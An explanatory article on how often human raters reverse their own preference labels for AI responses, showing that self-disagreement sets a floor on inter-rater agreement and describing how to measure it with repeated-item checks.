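# How Often Raters Reverse Their Own Preference Labels, and the Limit This Sets on Agreement

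## Preference labels, agreement and repeated items

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater thinks is better. Developers of AI assistants pay people to produce these labels in large numbers and use them to train models to give answers that people like. Raters often disagree with each other even though they follow written guidelines. A rater can also reverse her own label, which happens when she sees the same pair again some days later and picks the response she rejected before. The rate of reversals limits how often any two raters can agree, so it matters to anyone trying to raise agreement by improving the guidelines.

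Suppose a team of eight raters is using the fourth version of its guidelines. After each version, the raters labelled a new sample of pairs, and the team counted how often two raters chose the same response. Agreement rose from 61% to 68%, then to 70%, and stayed there with the fourth version. Someone now proposes a fifth version, which would mean collecting the difficult pairs, debating new rules, retraining everyone and labelling again. Some of the older labels may also no longer fit the new rules.

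The usual advice is to revise the guidelines and annotate again. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends doing this with the same experts, and says two rounds are usually enough, with more if agreement remains too low. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) warns that high agreement typically takes several revisions. In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), the researchers considered their guidelines precise once raters reached substantial agreement. This approach makes sense when raters disagree because the guidelines left something out. A team stuck at 70% doesn't know whether that is the cause, and finding out by trial is expensive. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert puts a typical multi-batch contract for human data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown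 out as goals and methods narrow.

### How raters produce a preference label

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, printed their guidelines in full, which few teams do. Their 16 raters compared long research reports written by AI systems. Each rater sees a query and two reports side by side, in random order and without the models' names. She notes what the query asks for, reads both reports to the end, compares them on four criteria and then has to choose one. She explains her main reason in a sentence or so and may record how confident she is. If the criteria conflict, she puts fit with the information need first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. A pair should take ten to fifteen minutes. At least three raters label each pair independently, and the majority decides the label.

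Other teams collect more than a bare choice. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, offered six grades of strength and no tie, plus a way to mark both responses as invalid. Whether to allow ties is a real decision. Lv and colleagues forbade them because, in pilot work, ties gathered on the borderline pairs and made these the noisiest part of the data. But a forced choice has a cost of its own on a near-tie, a pair whose two responses a rater finds almost equally good. She has to pick a side, and nothing much holds her to the same side next time. (A tie option doesn't cure this entirely, since she can then waver between "about the same" and "slightly better".)

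The meaning of a disagreement also depends on the guidelines. Raters for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests, so two of them can disagree and both have done the job perfectly. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to express a preference. The team with the four versions, by contrast, wants its raters to apply a common standard.

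The main use of the labels is to train a reward model, which learns to predict which response people will prefer. The model gives each response a score r, and the standard formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, and developers then train the assistant to write responses that score well. According to Lambert, almost everyone first reduces raters' graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". A choice the rater would have reversed a week later then looks the same in the training data as one she would never change.

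### Raw agreement and kappa

Take two raters who have labelled the same 100 pairs, with a forced choice between A and B. The numbers are invented.

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They made the same choice on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 70%. Some of that would have happened anyway. Rater 1 picked A half the time and Rater 2 picked it 60% of the time, so two people choosing at random with those habits would both land on A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs and both on B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its many rivals, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

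κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. If both raters had chosen A on 65 pairs and B on 5, and had disagreed on the other 30 with each choosing A on 15, raw agreement would still be 70%. But each rater would now pick A 80% of the time, so chance agreement would rise to 64% + 4% = 68% and kappa would fall to about 0.06.

When a team shuffles the order of the responses and forbids ties, each rater will usually pick A about half the time. Kappa is then roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable and recommends 0.8 as a minimum. For forced choices between two responses, these values correspond to raters agreeing on 80% and 90% of pairs. The team with 70% agreement has a kappa of 0.40. James points out that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

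Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of choosing A, so two raters who favour A to different degrees get a lower chance figure and a higher score. They're right, but the effect is tiny in the table above. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two raters' choices, which puts chance agreement at 50.5% and the result at 0.39. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which can be used with any number of raters, missing labels and graded scales.

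Agreement figures can mislead in more ways when raters also grade the strength of their preference. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts a clash between "A much better" and "B much better" far more heavily than one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", although the raters chose opposite responses in both cases. The team also calculated this figure after keeping only the three labels per pair that agreed best and dropping the pairs with large disagreements. This filtering is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but the resulting kappa doesn't measure how often two raters working independently choose the same response.

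### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Everything so far compares one rater with another. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three properties that a set of labels can have, and in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* he defines them by what can undermine them.

- **Stability** is a rater's ability to repeat her own labels when she goes through the same items again later. Inconsistency over time spoils it. Self-agreement measures it.
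- **Reproducibility**, which he also calls replicability, is the ability of different raters, working independently from the same instructions, to arrive at the same labels. Cross-rater agreement measures it.
- **Accuracy** is the match between the labels and a standard that people trust.

Preference data rarely come with such a standard. Lv and colleagues made one by discussing 20 practice pairs at length and settling on "gold" labels, so accuracy in their project means agreement with the researchers. Gold pairs make up 5% of every batch, and a rater who falls below 80% on them over a window of 50 has to stop and retrain. The team also computes a multi-rater version of kappa for each batch and reviews any batch below 0.4. These procedures check accuracy and reproducibility, but nothing in the guidelines checks stability, although the team nearly has the data to do so. Because the gold pairs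 come from the calibration set, raters see pairs they practised on again, but the team compares the second answer only with the gold label and not with the rater's own first answer.

Checking the stability of a rater's labels requires a repeated-item check, in which the team returns some pairs to the rater's queue after a while, unannounced, and counts how often she makes the same choice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this the standard method but notes that it takes time and money, and that it can reflect carelessness, distraction or a tired rater's lower standards as well as real uncertainty about the item. Few teams run these checks, and one annotation manager whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed doubted that anyone had ever run one.

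Stability has been neglected for a defensible reason. Hayes and Krippendorff consider reproducibility the strongest kind of reliability that one can feasibly test, and Krippendorff ranks stability below it as evidence. That ranking makes sense if the aim is to decide whether to trust a dataset, since a rater can apply an eccentric reading of the guidelines consistently for years. But reproducibility is less useful to a team that wants to know why agreement has stopped rising. As Krippendorff notes, it takes in both the instability of individual raters and the differences between them, and the resulting single number doesn't separate the two.

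### How one disagreement can have two causes

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A says in three lines to blot the stain, rinse it with cold water and use a wool detergent. Response B covers the same steps over most of a page, and also explains why hot water ruins wool and gives advice on old stains. Marta chooses A and Joel chooses B.

Perhaps Marta likes short answers and Joel likes thorough ones, and each would make the same choice every time. A rater's choice probability for a pair is the share of many imagined fresh viewings in which they would pick response A. Here, Marta's is 100% and Joel's is 0%.

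Or perhaps Marta is just as firm, while Joel finds the two responses about equally good. He values both the brevity and the warning about hot water. His choice probability is 50%, and he happened to pick B today, but he might have agreed with Marta at another time.

If Marta picks A and Joel picks B, their labels don't show whether they firmly disagree or can't decide. Adding more raters wouldn't help much, because a crowd split evenly between firm preferences for A and B produces the same labels as a crowd of people who can't decide. Showing Joel the pair again helps, because he will pick B again if his view is settled and switch half the time if he is wavering. But a wavering rater also repeats his choice half the time, so one repeat of one pair proves little, and a team needs a rate over many pairs.

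If Marta and Joel agree on 70 of 100 pairs, their disagreements could have different causes. They could have settled views on every pair, the same on 70 and opposite on 30. If they labeled all the pairs again, neither would reverse any choices. Alternatively, they could share settled views on 40 pairs and each choose effectively at random on the other 60. They would match on about half of those 60, again giving about 70% agreement overall, but in a second round each would reverse about 30 choices.

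Some researchers infer the causes of disagreement from a single round of labelling. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), a pilot of about 50 samples exposed gaps in the guidelines, which the team fixed before five annotators labelled each sample. Because the five almost never gave five different labels, the paper concludes that the remaining disagreements reflect differences that persisted after refinement, not systematic ambiguity in the guidelines. That may be true, but five people who all hesitated between the same two labels could never give five different ones either, so the argument leaves open whether the annotators differed from one another or were each unsure. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, sees the same gap more widely, because researchers who merge raters' answers into one and those who treat disagreement as a signal worth keeping both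 compare different people at one point in time.

An inconsistent rater can also go unnoticed for a long time. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on arguments with an unstated premise, describes a team that revised its guidelines over several sets of texts and found only on later review that one annotator had been inconsistent in every phase. The team attributed this to waning attention, and it led them to ask how to distinguish error from legitimate variation.

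Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose interpreting the two kinds of agreement together. Low cross-rater agreement with high self-agreement suggests that people hold different views. If both are low, the items are ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. They expect high cross-rater agreement with low self-agreement to be rare. The second case groups causes that need different fixes. Harvey and colleagues give more specific fixes. They recommend better instructions when the existing ones say too little or when labels depend on raters' own values. They suggest retraining or feedback for raters who don't follow the instructions, and reworking or removing items that don't contain enough information.

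### The floor under disagreement

When raters choose between two responses independently, they disagree with each other, on average, at least as often as they disagree with themselves. The team therefore first needs to know how often its raters reverse their own choices. If they reverse 25% of them when a pair is repeated, agreement cannot rise above 75%, or a kappa of about 0.5, unless they become more consistent. A fifth version of the guidelines that aligned everyone's views perfectly would raise agreement by five points and still miss the kappa target of 0.6. If raters reverse only 5% of their choices, most of the disagreement comes from differences between raters, and a well-chosen rule might remove a good part of it.

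Clearer instructions can lower the floor, because they can make one rater more consistent as well as settle differences between raters. Joel may waver over the wool jumper because nobody has told him whether brevity or completeness comes first, so he decides afresh each time. A rule that puts brevity first would make his labels more consistent and bring them closer to Marta's. The same rule wouldn't help with two responses that are equally short and equally correct. To find out which kind of pair is holding agreement at 70%, the team has to measure reversals under the current guidelines and again under the revised ones.

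## Splitting disagreement into reversals and differences between raters

A short calculation for one pair of responses gives the minimum rate of disagreement. Suppose Marta picks response A with probability p and Joel picks it with probability q. Suppose also that each choice is independent of the rater's own earlier choices and of the other rater's choices.

Marta and Joel disagree if she picks A and he picks B, or the other way round. The chance of this is

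p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Now show the pair to Marta twice. She can reverse her choice by going from A to B or from B to A, and each has probability p(1 − p), so she disagrees with herself at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Joel's rate is 2q(1 − q). The average of their two rates is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting this from the first line leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which equals (p − q)². Therefore

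disagreement between raters = average self-disagreement + (p − q)²

A square is never negative, which is why average self-disagreement is a floor. Two raters sit exactly on it when p = q.

In the wool jumper example, Marta always picks A and Joel can't decide, so p = 1 and q = 0.5, and they disagree half the time. Her self-disagreement is zero and his is 50%, for an average of 25%. The gap between their choice probabilities accounts for the other 25 percentage points. So only half of their disagreement comes from Joel's wavering, and the other half is a difference between raters, because Marta has a firm view that Joel doesn't share.

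The floor is the average of the two raters' reversal rates, so a rater can disagree with himself more often than he disagrees with a colleague. If Joel chose A with probability q = 0.6, he would disagree with himself 48% of the time but with Marta, who always chooses A, only 40%. A team that uses its least consistent rater's reversal rate as the floor for everyone will set it too high.

If raters may also call a tie, each of them has a probability for each of three outcomes. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for Marta's and q₁, q₂ and q₃ for Joel's. Their labels match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃, and the same steps as before lead to

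disagreement between raters = average self-disagreement + ½[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²]

With only two outcomes, the two squares are equal, and half their sum is (p − q)² again. Suppose Marta chooses A, a tie and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Joel with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. They disagree 66% of the time, and self-disagreement accounts for 62 of those percentage points. This measure counts a change from A to a tie the same as a change from A to B, although only the second is a reversal. A team that allows ties should therefore report the two kinds of change separately.

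The equation also holds for a larger group if the team averages the left side over all pairs of raters and the self-disagreement over all raters. The last term is then the average squared gap between two raters.

### The instability share

Averaged over many pairs of responses, the equation splits a team's disagreement into reversals and differences between raters. The instability share is the fraction that comes from reversals. It equals the average rate at which raters disagree with themselves divided by the average rate at which they disagree with each other.

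In an invented dataset, Marta and Joel both find half of the pairs clear and three tenths nearly tied, and they lean in opposite directions on the remaining fifth.

| Type of pair | Proportion of pairs | Marta picks A | Joel picks A | Average self-disagreement | Disagreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Near-tie | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
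| Contested | 20% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 25.0% | 74.0% |
| All pairs | 100% | | | 24.2% | 34.0% |

The bottom row weights each type by how common it is. The instability share is 24.2 / 34.0, or 71%. Marta and Joel now agree on 66% of pairs. If they shared the same views but stayed as inconsistent as they are, they would agree on about 76%.

The contested pairs account for 14.8 of the 34 points of disagreement, and the near-ties for 14.4. Someone who collected every pair the two raters disagreed on, in order to write a new rule, would therefore find about as many contested pairs as near-ties, where there is no difference of opinion to resolve.

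(The order of operations matters. The team should average the two rates over all pairs first and divide afterwards. Working out a share for each type of pair and averaging those would give 87% here, because the clear pairs would count for a lot while contributing little disagreement.)

The 76% also depends on what "sharing the same views" means. If Joel adopts Marta's leaning on the contested pairs and both pick A with probability 0.9, agreement rises to 77%. If Marta adopts Joel's, it rises to 74%. If they meet in the middle at 0.55, agreement only reaches 71%, because the difference between them is gone but each contested pair is now a near-tie on which both raters' labels are unstable.

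The 76% also depends on self-disagreement staying at 24.2%. If a rule also settled the near-ties, moving both raters from 0.6 to 0.9, agreement would rise to about 85%.

Biostatisticians call this ratio the coefficient of individual agreement. Barnhart, Haber and colleagues introduced it for continuous measurements, and Gao (2010), in *Assessing Observer Agreement for Categorical Observations*, derives it for yes-or-no labels from the same kind of choice probabilities. The coefficient is meant to show whether one observer could replace another. If two doctors disagree with each other barely more than each disagrees with herself, it makes little difference which of them reads the scan. Gao therefore considers a value near 1 good and 0.8 the minimum for acceptable agreement. Below 0.8, two observers disagree with each other more than 25% more often than one observer disagrees with herself.

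The thesis applies this to ten radiologists who each read mammograms from 150 women and read them again four months later in a random order. Gao counted a reading as positive if the radiologist marked it as suggestive of cancer, and compared the most accurate radiologist with each of the other nine. The coefficient ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. For the pair with the highest coefficient, about three quarters of the disagreement would have remained if both radiologists had applied the same standard as consistently as they applied their own. For the pair with the lowest, only about a third would have remained, so discussing what counts as suspicious might have reduced their disagreement a lot.

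An instability share near 1 is discouraging for the team considering a fifth version of its guidelines, because it leaves little disagreement that a shared standard could fix. It also doesn't show that the labels are good, since two raters who toss coins have a share of exactly 1. Gao repeats a warning from Barnhart and colleagues that one should check whether self-disagreement is acceptable before calculating the ratio.

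### The share calculated from kappas

Teams often report kappa and leave out the raw rates. The share can still be recovered, because kappa has an equivalent form in terms of disagreement, which Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find more intuitive:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

So 1 − κ is the observed disagreement as a fraction of chance disagreement. The same coefficients work for one rater's two rounds as for two raters, as *Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data* points out, provided that one arranges the data properly. Dividing one result by the other gives

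(1 − self-agreement kappa) / (1 − cross-rater kappa)

If chance disagreement is the same for both kappas, it cancels, leaving the instability share. In the invented dataset, shuffling the order of the responses makes chance agreement 50% throughout. The cross-rater kappa is 0.32 and the average self-agreement kappa is 0.52, so the instability share is (1 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.48 / 0.68, or 71% again.

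When chance agreement differs, the kappa shortcut can be far off. Suppose two raters never read the responses. One picks the response on the left 90% of the time, and the other tosses a fair coin. The first disagrees with herself on 18% of repeats and the second on 50%, for an average of 34%. They disagree with each other on 50%, so the true share is 34/50, or 68%. But the shortcut gives 100%, because neither rater's labels depend on the responses and all three kappas are therefore zero. The shortcut misses the difference between the raters' habits, which is the weakness in Cohen's kappa that Hayes and Krippendorff object to.

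Real raters aren't this extreme, and the two versions should be close when responses are shuffled and choices are forced. If one label category is rare, or raters use a tie option at very different rates, asking for the raw disagreement rates is safer.

### When the floor fails or misleads

The algebra is exact, but a team never observes choice probabilities directly. It measures how often raters change their answers on repeated items and how often they disagree with each other. Several things can make the rate of changed answers a poor estimate of the floor on disagreement.

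A rater who remembers the pair may repeat her earlier answer without reconsidering it. If this happens on a third of the repeats in the invented dataset, measured self-disagreement falls from 24.2% to 16.1%, and the instability share falls from 71% to 47%. The team would conclude that a common standard could remove 18 points of disagreement, when it could remove only about 10. The interval between the two viewings matters because memory makes revising the guidelines look more promising than it is.

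Drift has the opposite effect. If Marta's views change between March and June, she is in effect two raters, and the equation applies to them, so her measured self-disagreement includes the squared gap between her old and new choice probabilities. This would be a serious problem if the team revised its guidelines between the two sessions, because a rater who followed the new guidelines would look unstable.

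A small example in Gao's thesis shows how drift can push coders' disagreement with themselves above their disagreement with each other, although Gao doesn't interpret it that way. Two coders went through 49 research abstracts twice, recording whether a certain type of content was present. The first coder changed two answers and the second changed seven. Average self-disagreement was therefore 9.2%, while disagreement between the coders was 8.2%. The ratio is 1.13, which should be impossible. Gao takes it as a sign of satisfactory agreement and contrasts it with kappa, which was −0.04 in the first round and 1 in the second. But six of the second coder's seven changes were from absent to present, and each of the six matched her colleague's answer. She seems more likely to have settled on a new reading of the category than to have wavered. With so few abstracts, the ratio could also be above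 1 by luck, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 1.36.

Disagreement between raters can also fall below the floor if their choices aren't independent. Two people who discuss the pairs will agree more often than their separate choice probabilities imply. Something similar happens if both raters lean towards the response on the left and see the responses in the same positions, but the team swaps those positions for the repeats. The lean then makes the raters agree with each other more often, while also making each of them reverse her own labels more often.

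Both rates also have to come from the same kinds of pairs and the same raters. If the team in the example repeated only near-ties, it would measure 48% self-disagreement against 34% disagreement between raters, a share of 141%. If it repeated only clear pairs, the share would be 28%. Repeating only clear pairs is probably the more common mistake, because teams often repeat items to catch careless raters, and easy items suit that purpose. Giving the repeats only to the most experienced raters would also tend to make the floor look lower than it is for the whole group.

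Small samples also make estimates of agreement imprecise. Vanbelle and colleagues give an invented example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% and have a kappa of 0.69, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00. Under the paper's assumptions, six raters would each need to classify 111 recordings to estimate an agreement rate of around 80% to within five percentage points either way.

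The instability share is less certain still, because it divides one estimate by another. Gao gives an approximate variance for it. If S is the estimated self-disagreement and D the estimated disagreement between raters, then

Var(S/D) ≈ (S/D)² × [Var(S)/S² + Var(D)/D² − 2Cov(S, D)/(SD)]

The last term helps a little, since pairs that make raters reverse themselves also tend to make them disagree with each other. For the invented dataset, with Marta and Joel both labelling every pair twice, 100 pairs would give a 95% interval from about 52% to 91%. At 52%, about half of the disagreement would come from differences between raters, and at 91%, almost none would. With 400 pairs, the interval would be about 61% to 81%, narrow enough to base a decision on. In Gao's simulations, a study of 50 items needed at least three readings from one of the observers for a reliable estimate.

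### Occasion noise in numeric ratings

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein similarly divide unwanted variation in professional judgement into three types, which are summarised in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Level noise is variation in people's averages, such as one judge handing down longer sentences than another. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist reading the same mammogram differently on different days.

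For numeric ratings the three add up as variances. Take two ratings of the same response and square the difference between them. If they come from one rater on two occasions, the average is twice the occasion variance. If they come from two raters, it is twice the sum of all three variances. Gao gives the ratio that follows:

instability share = occasion variance / (level variance + pattern variance + occasion variance)

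With a level variance of 0.2, a pattern variance of 0.5 and an occasion variance of 0.3, the share is 30%.

The book concludes that occasion noise isn't the largest of the three types, because a person's judgment usually differs less from her own a week earlier than from someone else's today. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects actual performance and the rest is noise. That figure covers all three types, so it can't be used to estimate how often a manager would change her own mind.

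Applying any of this to preference labels would be risky. A rater who gives every response an extra point still prefers the same one. Comparing two responses therefore removes level noise, and in the example above, occasion noise's share for the difference between two scores would rise to 0.3 / 0.8, or about 38%. But comparing also removes part of the occasion noise, such as the effect of a good mood that raises both scores equally. Whether the share is higher or lower for comparisons than for ratings depends on how much of the occasion noise is mood and how much is a changed opinion of one response.

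### Correction for attenuation

The psychologist Charles Spearman dealt with the same difficulty in 1904, for correlations. Two imperfect measurements correlate less strongly than the things they measure, and his correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the measurement error. Vanbelle and colleagues describe the theory behind it, in which an observed score is a true score plus error, and reliability is the squared correlation between the observed and true scores. The true scores are out of reach, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated measurements. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, then

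corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

For forced choices in shuffled order, kappa can replace the correlations. In the invented dataset, Marta's self-agreement kappa is 0.55, Joel's is 0.49, and their cross-rater kappa is 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by √(0.55 × 0.49) gives 0.62.

The corrected kappa of 0.62 is the correlation between Marta's and Joel's choice probabilities across all the pairs. It helps in judging how similar their underlying preferences are, since the uncorrected 0.32 makes them look less alike than they are. But the kappa between their actual labels will never reach 0.62. If their views became identical and their consistency stayed the same, it would rise to about 0.52, which corresponds to 76% agreement. A team that corrected its kappa for attenuation and compared the result with a target of 0.6 would wrongly conclude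 that it had met the target.

Any error in the self-agreement figures also affects the corrected value. Drift lowers self-agreement and so raises the corrected value, sometimes above 1. If raters remember their earlier labels, self-agreement rises and the correction makes the raters look less alike than they are.

### The disagreement deconvolution

A more recent method, from *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), tries to recover each rater's settled opinion and discard the rest. The paper deals with classifiers, models that sort items into categories such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Developers usually score a classifier against the majority label for each item, which ignores the raters who disagreed. Scoring it against every individual label includes those raters, but penalises the classifier whenever a rater slips or wavers.

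Their solution is to score it against primary labels. A rater's primary label for an item is the one she would give most often if she labelled it many times, attentively and with no memory of her earlier answers. In the terms used here, it is A if her choice probability is above 50% and B if it is below. The method first estimates how often a label differs from the rater's primary one, which the paper calls the flip rate, f. A rater with flip rate f disagrees with herself at a rate r = 2f(1 − f), the same expression as before, and solving for f gives

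f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

One group of comments in a large toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit had a self-disagreement rate of 29.1%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 17.6%. The second step subtracts the flip rate from the observed proportion of each label and rescales the result. If six of ten raters called one of these comments toxic, the estimated share of toxic primary labels is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. Finally, the method draws ten labels per comment from the adjusted proportions and scores the classifier against them.

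Gordon and colleagues calculate the flip rate separately for groups of comments with similar levels of disagreement. This is necessary because the relationship between r and f is curved, so mixing easy and hard items makes the estimated flip rate too low. In the invented dataset, putting the overall self-disagreement of 24.2% into the formula gives a flip rate of 14%, but the correct average over the three types of pair is 17.5%.

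On the Jigsaw data, which included about 100,000 repeated labels, they tested an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. It scores a perfect 1.0 against the majority labels by construction. Against the raw individual labels it scored 0.70, and against the estimated primary labels 0.73. Removing the reversals therefore made up only a small part of the loss, and most of it seems to come from people with settled but different ideas of what is toxic. (A reward model scored against single preference labels faces a ceiling of the same kind.)

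They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating the rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The observed flip rate was 10.1%, close to the 11.2% estimated from repeats. The adjustment brought the classifier's accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure calculated from those most frequent answers.

Primary labels are awkward for near-ties. A rater who would pick A on 60% of viewings gets the same primary label as one who would always pick A. Marta and Joel have the same primary label on 80% of their pairs, more than the 76% they could reach by sharing the same views, because the calculation treats every near-tie as firm agreement. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person who gives different answers at different times might accept either one. They also assume that primary labels stay the same throughout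 the work, so drift is a problem here too.

Many datasets contain no repeats. For these, the paper trains a model to learn each rater's habits from how similar raters label, and uses the model's error rate as an estimate of the flip rate. On the Jigsaw data, this estimate averaged 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from actual repeats. On a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, it was 22.6%, compared with 5.4%, an error large enough to make raters who rarely change their minds appear to do so often.

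## How to run a repeated-item check

Few teams have the repeated labels that these calculations need. *Consistency is Key* found 56 papers that report self-agreement among the more than 80,000 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. More than half of the 56 deal with machine translation. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten members of annotation teams in late 2025. Very few had measured self-agreement, although one called it "low-hanging fruit" for judging an annotator's work.

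According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), widely used public preference datasets seldom contain two ratings of the same response by the same person. An exception is PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, where the researchers found 136 cases of one annotator rating the same or nearly the same response twice. A team can search its own data for such duplicates before paying for new labels, but it will probably have to run a repeated-item check.

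### Which pairs and which raters

To estimate an overall reversal rate, the team should draw the repeated pairs at random from everything its raters label. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) drew 20 of 1,800 scenarios at random and repeated the same 20 for every participant. That makes participants easy to compare, but 20 scenarios are a small sample of 1,800. Using more pairs, with fewer raters on each, gives a better estimate of the overall rate.

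It is tempting to repeat only the pairs that raters disagreed on, since those are the ones that hold agreement down. This inflates the reversal rate, and the size of the inflation follows from the choice probabilities. If Marta picks A with probability p and Joel with probability q, the chance that they disagree the first time and Marta then reverses is

p(1 − q)(1 − p) + (1 − p)q·p = p(1 − p)

Her overall reversal rate is 2p(1 − p), so half of her reversals fall on pairs where she and Joel disagreed, whatever Joel's q is. Those pairs make up 34% of the invented dataset, so her reversal rate is about 36% on them, 18% on the pairs they agreed on, and 24% overall.

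The inflated rate equals half the instability share (36% against 71% here), so a team that can repeat only the disagreements can double the rate to get the share. This works for forced choices, and only if both raters who disagreed see the pair again and nothing else has changed.

A team that wants to study disagreements closely and also know its overall reversal rate should sample pairs where raters disagreed separately from pairs where they agreed, then weight each group's reversal rate by its share of all pairs. With disagreements at 34% of pairs, and reversal rates of 36% for disagreements and 18% for agreements, the overall rate is 0.34 × 36% + 0.66 × 18% = 24%. Pooling 100 pairs from each group without weighting would give 27%.

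The repeated items should go to the raters whose agreement with each other the team is trying to explain, and those raters should judge overlapping sets of pairs. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), each of five evaluators received a separate set of comparisons, which allowed more comparisons to be covered but left no shared judgements from which to calculate a kappa.

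Raters also drop out. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 of the 30 raters who began the relabelling experiment finished it, and those who return for a second round may well be more careful than those who don't. The team should recalculate cross-rater agreement for the returning raters alone before comparing it with self-agreement.

A team of eight could take 170 random pairs, have two raters label each one, and later give each pair to the same two raters again. This produces 340 repeats, or about 43 per rater, and the same labels can also be used to compare raters with each other.

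### How long to wait

A longer wait between the two ratings makes raters less likely to remember their first label, and also gives their judgment more time to drift, so the interval has to be a compromise. Two studies have measured how the result changes with the interval, but neither used preference labels.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, had annotators link Chinese characters to the English words that translate them, then repeat the task later. They compared each repeat with the original by F-score, which combines the share of links in each version that also appear in the other. The F-score fell from 98.2% after one week to 97.1% after two weeks and 94.5% after a month, so the mismatch roughly tripled between the first week and the end of the month.

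Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, looked at shorter intervals. Crowdworkers rated 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes became more common as the interval grew.

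In most of the 56 papers in the archive, raters saw the repeats in the same session as the originals, though fifteen papers don't give enough detail to tell. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result suggests that same-session repeats make raters look more consistent than they would be a few days later.

Neither study identifies the right interval between ratings, because the reversal rate rises both when annotators forget their earlier answers and when they drift in how they apply the rules. If forgetting were the only cause, the rate should climb for a while and then level off at the true value. Li and colleagues found that the mismatch grew by about one percentage point a week without levelling off. Their annotators may still have been forgetting after a month, or they may have been drifting.

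Researchers have left very different gaps between the first and second labels. The relabelling experiment in *Consistency is Key* used a two-week gap, partly because of these two studies. Shvets had an expert annotate myths again after five weeks to ten months to limit memory effects, but a gap that long also gives the expert a lot of time to change their interpretation.

A team can test its interval by repeating a random half of the items after one week and the other half after three, keeping the guidelines unchanged. If the two reversal rates are similar, the choice of interval matters little. If the rate is clearly higher after three weeks, the team has to work out whether raters still remembered their earlier labels at one week or their standards had drifted by three.

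### Hiding the repeat and swapping the order

Repeated pairs should be mixed in with new ones, without telling raters about them or showing their earlier answers. A rater who recognises a test may try to recall what she said instead of judging the responses again, or may work more carefully than usual. Keeping repeats to a small part of each batch makes them harder to spot.

Swapping the positions of the two responses on the repeat helps disguise the pair and catches raters who favour one side. A rater who picks the left-hand response 90% of the time without reading anything would reverse 18% of her choices if the order stayed the same, but 82% if it were swapped.

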